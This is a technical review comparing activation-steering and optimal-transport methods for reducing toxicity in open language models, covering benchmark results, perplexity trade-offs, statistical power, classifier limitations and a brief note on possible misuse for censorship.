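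COBRAS uses the Sinkhorn algorithm to fit an entropic transport plan between toxic and non-toxic activations, with squared arc length as the cost. It uses the plan to weight a steering direction that points towards nearby non-toxic activations and away from nearby toxic ones, rather than turning the plan into a transport map. COBRAS follows this direction in several small steps and recomputes it after each one. It moves activations less if they already point in the non-toxic direction, or if the prompt is unlike the training data. Arc length, like squared distance, does not measure the effect on token probabilities.

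Dalili and colleagues tested COBRAS on RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the average toxicity score from Perspective and then generation perplexity. CAA is the mean shift, and MiMiC is Singh and colleagues' mean-and-covariance map.

| | Falcon 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.255 (15.4) | 0.207 (18.5) | 0.218 (18.6) | 0.194 (22.2) |
| CAA | 0.076 (75.6) | 0.167 (18.9) | 0.152 (19.6) | 0.119 (28.2) |
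| MiMiC | 0.240 (15.0) | 0.192 (18.9) | 0.198 (18.7) | 0.176 (21.2) |
| Linear-AcT | 0.240 (16.1) | 0.189 (18.8) | 0.199 (18.5) | 0.181 (22.6) |
| COBRAS | 0.138 (15.3) | 0.096 (20.6) | 0.107 (20.1) | 0.114 (23.8) |

COBRAS lowered the toxicity score by 41% to 54%, and perplexity rose modestly except on Falcon, where it did not rise. The two transport maps reduced toxicity much less than the mean shift did. Linear-AcT lowered the score by only 6% to 9%, probably because the methods here steer a single layer, while Apple's experiments steered dozens of places in the model. The mean shift damaged the text much more than the transport maps on Falcon and Qwen. On Mistral, however, it left less toxicity than either map at about the same perplexity.

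COBRAS's lead over other recent methods is smaller. SphericalSteer also moves activations on a sphere, but without a transport plan. On Mistral it reached 0.099, and its difference from COBRAS is within the variation between runs. When Dalili and colleagues replaced the sphere with ordinary Euclidean space, performance fell, but they tested this on truthfulness, not toxicity.

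## What the experiments share and where they differ

In most of the experiments, researchers fit a map on 32 to a few thousand comments of each kind, toxic and non-toxic, and apply it to a fairly small open model. The model then continues prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and a classifier scores the continuations. The table below gives the share of toxicity that each map removed and the change in both perplexities, relative to the unsteered model. A dash marks a missing figure.

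| Study | Map and model | Test | Toxicity removed | Fixed-text perplexity | Generation perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Mean-and-covariance map, selective, GPT-2 Large | Harmless prompts, 25 draws, Perspective | 64% | +7% | +24% |
| Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues | RADIANT, GPT-2 Large | As above | 64% | – | +10% |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | Linear-AcT, Gemma 2 2B | Mixed prompts, share flagged by RoBERTa | 87% | +6% | +20% |
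| Rodríguez and colleagues | Linear-AcT, Llama 3 8B | As above | 77% | +6% | +11% |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | LinEAS, Gemma 2 2B | As above | 82% | +5% | – |
| *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* | LinEAS with a gate, Gemma 2 2B | TET prompts, share flagged by RoBERTa | 88% | +5% | – |
| Abdullaev and colleagues | CHaRS, Gemma 2 2B | Mixed prompts, share flagged by RoBERTa | 82% | +5% | 0% |
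| *One Vector or Many?* | 32-cluster map at strength 3, Granite 3.1 2B | Toxic prompts, average toxic-bert score | 91% | – | about +59% |
| Dixon and colleagues | Weighted LinEAS, Gemma 2 2B | Mixed prompts, share flagged by RoBERTa | 76% | +7% | – |
| Dalili and colleagues | COBRAS, Mistral 7B | RealToxicityPrompts, average Perspective score | 54% | – | +11% |

### Which rows are comparable

The tests differ too much for the table to rank the methods. The two GPT-2 experiments use only harmless prompts, the Granite experiment uses only toxic ones, and the gated version of LinEAS was tested on the harder TET prompts. RADIANT and the mean-and-covariance map were tested on the same model with the same protocol, so their rows are the closest to a fair comparison, but changes in Perspective may still have affected their results differently.

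The measured reduction in toxicity can also depend on whether an experiment reports the average score or the share of flagged texts, even for the same outputs. In Makarov's experiment on Gemma, the mean shift at strength 3 lowered the average toxicity score by 85% and the number of continuations scoring at least 0.5 by 89%, from about 465 to 50. The 32-cluster map on Granite lowered the average score by 91% and the number of such continuations by 95%.

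The number of continuations per prompt has little effect on the relative reduction in toxicity, as long as toxicity is rare. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, toxicity probabilities of 0.25 and 0.09 over 25 continuations would correspond to about 1.14% and 0.38% per continuation. That is a 67% reduction, close to the 64% in the table.

The perplexity columns are also hard to compare across studies, because generation perplexity depends on the second model, which differs between them. Makarov reports the median over prompts, because a handful of collapsed continuations had perplexities in the hundreds of thousands and would dominate an average.

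### The choice of perplexity changes the ranking

In one experiment, Linear-AcT raised Gemma's Wikipedia perplexity by 6% and its generation perplexity by 20%. The increases were 2% and 14% for the mean shift, and 7% and 11% for ITI-C. ITI-C therefore looks the most harmful of the three on Wikipedia and the least harmful on generated text. However, successful detoxification may itself raise generation perplexity, so ITI-C's smaller increase may partly reflect the slightly higher toxicity it left.

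Wikipedia text may be too easy a test. Makarov points out that the comments used to fit the maps come from Wikipedia's talk pages, so Wikipedia text is close to what the maps were fitted on. When Makarov steered every layer of Gemma at full strength, perplexity on harmless human-written continuations from RealToxicityPrompts rose by 24% to 26%. Published increases on Wikipedia text for the same kinds of method range from 1.5% to 7.2%. Makarov did not test whether the choice of text explains the difference.

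Results for a single method also vary between studies. Five of them tested Linear-AcT on Gemma 2 2B with RealToxicityPrompts.

| Study | Flagged outputs | Toxicity removed | Wikipedia perplexity | Generation perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez and colleagues (original experiment) | 4.17% → 0.56% | 87% | +5.8% | +19.6% |
| Rodríguez and colleagues (LinEAS experiment) | 4.00% → 1.60% | 60% | −0.1% | – |
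| Abdullaev and colleagues | 2.93% → 0.67% | 77% | +1.5% | +0.5% |
| The A-LQR study | 4.16% → 0.92% | 78% | – | −2.0% |
| Dixon and colleagues | 3.3% → 0.5% | 85% | +0.4% | – |

These gaps are as large as many of the differences between rival methods. Some have known causes. The LinEAS experiment used only 32 comments of each kind and changed attention outputs. In the original experiment, changing attention outputs also did less damage than changing normalisation outputs. Placement cannot easily explain the difference between the first and third rows, however, because Abdullaev and colleagues' code also applies its maps to Gemma's normalisation outputs. Even without steering, the share of outputs flagged differs between these two studies (4.17% and 2.93%), which is unlikely to be chance. A new method that beats its developers' rerun of Linear-AcT may therefore not beat the originally published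 Linear-AcT figures.

### Six completions in a thousand

When a method works well, the classifier flags very few completions. Linear-AcT's rate of 0.56% is about six completions per 1,000 prompts. If the true rate were 0.56%, chance alone would put most runs of 1,000 between 2 and 10 flagged completions, or 0.2% to 1.0%. Rodríguez and colleagues averaged five runs, which narrows the plausible range to about 0.4% to 0.8%.

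That is still too wide for the comparisons that researchers want to make. If a new map left 30% less toxicity than one with a rate of 0.56%, an experiment would need about 26,000 texts per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Most of the experiments have 3,000 to 5,000. Makarov got more statistical power from 3,000 prompts by choosing toxic ones, which lead to many more toxic continuations, and by comparing the methods prompt by prompt on a continuous score.

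Choosing settings on the test results, as Rodríguez and colleagues did, tends to make a method look better than it is. If ten settings all had a true toxicity rate of 0.56% and each were tested on 5,000 texts, the lowest measured rate would average about 0.40%, almost 30% below the true rate. Methods with more settings to try benefit more from this bias. Makarov also picked configurations after pilot runs on the same 3,000 prompts, but then checked the chosen map on a second model and on other layers and random seeds. These checks revealed one weakness, at a quarter of Gemma's depth, where the 32-cluster map left only 1% less toxicity than the mean shift at strength 3, compared with 39% less at the middle layer.

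### How much transport adds to the mean shift

The next table compares the mean shift with a transport map within each study that tested both. It uses Gemma 2 2B wherever possible, to avoid selecting the model with the most favorable results. The last column shows which method had the lower perplexity.

| Study | Unsteered | Mean shift | Transport map | Lower perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, GPT-2 Large, toxicity probability | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 (mean and covariance) | Mean shift |
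| Rodríguez and colleagues | 4.17% | 0.54% | 0.56% (Linear-AcT) | Mean shift |
| The A-LQR study | 4.16% | 0.50% | 0.92% (Linear-AcT) | About equal |
| Rodríguez and colleagues, 32 comments | 4.00% | 0.80% | 0.73% (LinEAS) | LinEAS, by far |
| *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, no gate, TET | 18.53% | 4.51% | 6.50% (LinEAS) | LinEAS |
| The same, with a gate | 18.53% | 3.48% | 2.26% (LinEAS) | Mean shift |
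| *One Vector or Many?*, strength 3, average score | 0.167 | 0.025 | 0.015 (32 clusters) | Mean shift |
| Dalili and colleagues, Mistral 7B, average score | 0.207 | 0.167 | 0.189 (Linear-AcT) | About equal |

Transport leaves clearly less toxicity in three rows, but each result needs qualification. On GPT-2, applying the mean shift to every activation removed most of the difference. On Gemma, a single well-chosen vector did nearly as well as the 32 clusters. On Qwen 7B, gated LinEAS did worse than the gated mean shift.

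These experiments do not show that matching the full shape of the non-toxic distribution reduces toxicity more than a good fixed vector does. A well-fitted mean shift provides most of the benefit, and the extra gains from transport are small, inconsistent or accompanied by higher perplexity.

The strongest evidence against this verdict is the A-LQR study's result on Qwen 2.5 14B, where Linear-AcT removed most of the toxicity and the mean shift removed none. Most of the other comparisons use models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the slopes may matter more in larger ones. But Linear-AcT did little to reduce toxicity on Qwen 2.5 32B.

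The slopes may also help with other tasks. Rodríguez and colleagues used both versions of AcT to make Gemma choose true answers on the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA. Accuracy rose from 21.1% to 25.1% with the mean shift and 26.0% with Linear-AcT, while MMLU accuracy fell by similar amounts. The 0.9-point difference between the two versions is larger than the variation between runs. On Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.3 points, which is within that variation.

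Comparisons between transport maps and the mean shift depend heavily on the quality of the mean-shift baseline. In the LinEAS experiments, Rodríguez and colleagues computed the mean-shift vector from 32 comments of each kind. Applying it at Gemma's middle layer did not reduce toxicity, as 4.93% of outputs were flagged, compared with 4.00% without steering. Makarov also applied a mean shift at the middle layer, but computed it from the tokens of 2,000 comments of each kind. At strength 1, it lowered the average toxicity score from 0.167 to 0.092. The amount of data is the most likely explanation for the different results, but the tests also used different prompts and classifiers. A transport map that outperforms a mean shift computed from 32 comments might not outperform a better-fitted one.

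### Where the fluency goes

The best-supported explanation for lost fluency is that the maps also move harmless activations. When Singh and colleagues applied the mean-and-covariance map to every activation, not just those near the toxic mean, WikiText-2 perplexity more than doubled. Similarly, adding the DSAS gate to the mean shift removed the rise in Gemma's Wikipedia perplexity and reduced toxicity further.

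A second explanation is that steering produces activations outside the range that occurred in training. Rodríguez and colleagues use this to argue against fixed vectors, which don't correct the spread of the toxic activations. Their earlier results don't support this argument, since Linear-AcT, which does correct the spread, raised Gemma's Wikipedia perplexity more than the mean shift did. Their test of the range restriction shows that extrapolating a fitted line is risky, but not that a moved activation is harmful merely because it is unusual for non-toxic text.

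Errors can also compound across layers. In the LinEAS experiments, applying the mean shift at every layer ruined both Gemma and DeepSeek. Applying it only at the middle layer left Gemma's MMLU accuracy at 51.5% and DeepSeek's Wikipedia perplexity at 8.73, both close to the unsteered values. But steering one layer also changes activations less in total, so the comparison does not separate the effect of compounding errors from that of stronger overall steering.

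Fitting the maps in order should limit such compounding, but it has not preserved fluency. When Rodríguez and colleagues refitted the mean shift layer by layer, Wikipedia perplexity rose slightly, from 14.11 to 14.21 on Gemma and from 9.35 to 9.56 on Llama. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues also saw perplexity rise in their reruns.

The remaining possible explanation is that the mean-and-covariance map stretches directions in which toxic activations vary little, which magnifies estimation errors. The jump in perplexity on GPT-2 fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that the map acted on the wrong activations. Singh and colleagues did not limit the stretch to see whether perplexity recovered. This test would take little extra work, since shrinkage already provides a way to limit the stretch.

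Makarov's results suggest a related problem, which is that activations move perpendicular to the mean shift. With the blurred transport plan that ruined the text, the perpendicular part of a typical token's displacement was 0.72 to 0.94 times as long as the mean shift. With the sharp plan, which kept the text readable, it was 0.29 to 0.44 times as long. Makarov proposes this perpendicular movement as a possible cause of the ruined text but did not test it.

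### What the toxicity scores miss

Toxicity classifiers give broken text low toxicity scores. Rodríguez and colleagues dismiss the low toxicity of the collapsed DeepSeek model for this reason, noting that "random sentences are not toxic". Milder damage also lowers the scores. On Granite at strength 2, the 32-cluster map with a blurred plan left 36% less toxicity than the version with a sharp plan. Its text was also visibly worse, with 82% of four-word sequences distinct, compared with about 90% under the mean shift.

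Repetition can also inflate toxicity scores before steering. Makarov's models always chose the most probable token, which often makes models repeat themselves. After a prompt in which someone calls Ryan "a complete idiot", unsteered Gemma repeated the insult twice more. With the 32-cluster map, it wrote "he's not a very good candidate" instead, and the toxicity score dropped from 0.925 to 0.001. Some of the average reduction may come from preventing such repetition, which would be rarer with ordinary sampling.

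Steering also makes the output more toxic on some prompts, which an average doesn't show. At strength 2 on Granite, the 32-cluster map scored at least 0.05 lower than the mean shift on about 10% of prompts and at least 0.05 higher on 7%. On Gemma the figures were about 6% and 4.5%. Most continuations changed in wording but not much in toxicity.

The classifiers also measure slightly different things. On unsteered text, toxic-bert's scores had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with those of the offensive-language classifier and about 0.7 with those of the ToxiGen classifier.

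Researchers knew about several of these problems before anyone applied transport maps to toxicity. Makarov cites *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) for the finding that automatic scores can diverge from human judgment after strong detoxification. Classifiers also tend to flag text simply because it mentions an identity group, so a model that learns to satisfy them can get worse at harmless text by or about marginalised groups. Makarov did not measure this effect, and neither Wikipedia perplexity nor MMLU would reveal it, because neither reports separate results for dialects or for text about particular groups.

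An experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how a map can capture an unintended feature. They moved the activations of tweets in Standard American English towards those of tweets in African-American English, then trained a classifier to predict sentiment. When dialect and sentiment were unrelated, accuracy fell only from 84.5% to 83.8% with the mean-and-covariance map. When 95% of the positive tweets were in African-American English, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 64.7% with either map. Much of that loss occurred because the classifier could no longer use dialect as a shortcut for predicting sentiment, but the two concepts had become hard to separate. If annotators label comments in one dialect as toxic more often, a map fitted on those labels will probably move activations away from both the dialect and the toxicity.

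Jigsaw will shut down Perspective API at the end of 2026, and after that nobody will be able to score new methods on the scale used for GPT-2 and COBRAS. The RoBERTa classifier and toxic-bert have public weights, so later researchers can still score new methods with the same classifiers.

### Comparing side effects at equal toxicity

A fair comparison has to control either the damage to the model or the toxicity of its output. Apple's researchers control the damage by limiting the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text, while Makarov compares transport maps at equal toxicity.

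Makarov's approach follows *Steering under compression*, a 2026 study by Saurav Bhandari and Benjamin Wade that measures how much general ability a model loses when steering changes its behaviour by a given amount. According to Makarov, they tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found the same loss with 8-bit weights as at full precision. Their results for 4-bit weights were inconclusive.

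Comparing the methods at equal toxicity instead of equal strength also changes which one does less damage to harmless text. At equal strength, the 32-cluster map raised perplexity on harmless prompts more than the mean shift did. But when Makarov matched the two for toxicity, with the map at strength λ = 2, the map did less damage on both models. A developer who wants a particular level of toxicity should compare methods at that level, not at λ = 1.

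### Prompting as a rival

Another alternative to steering is to ask the model to be polite. Prompting did poorly in the LinEAS experiments, but those used base models, and it looks much stronger on instruction-tuned models. *Beyond Steering Vector*, by Jin, Deng and colleagues, cites AxBench, a large benchmark of methods for adding concepts to a model's output, as evidence that prompting often beats steering. Existing steering methods also work poorly for concepts outside their training data. The paper's own method, FLAS, learns a velocity for each activation that depends on the requested concept, and moves the activation in many small steps. The paper reports that FLAS is the first learned method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench. Its combined scores on new concepts were 1.015 with the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 1.113 with the 9B version.

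The paths that FLAS learned are curved and differ between tokens. Under optimal transport with squared distance, each activation moves in a straight line, and the mean shift moves all of them in parallel. The success of curved paths suggests that the shortest path may not be the most useful for controlling text. AxBench doesn't settle whether this holds for toxicity, because adding a concept is a different task from avoiding one. For developers, the more practical question is still whether a transport map works better than a well-written instruction to a chat model.

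### Censorship and other misuse

The mathematics is not specific to toxicity. The program needs only two sets of text, and it moves the model's activations from those typical of one set towards those typical of the other. If the source set contained criticism of a government and the target set contained praise, the same code would fit a map that suppresses dissent. Rodríguez and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that their method could lead to "censorship or misinformation tools". They add that steering is no reason to neglect clean training data.

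Swapping the two sets would give a map towards toxic text. Makarov notes that a negative strength could also make a model more toxic, but did not test whether clustered maps would do this more effectively than the mean shift. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model has.
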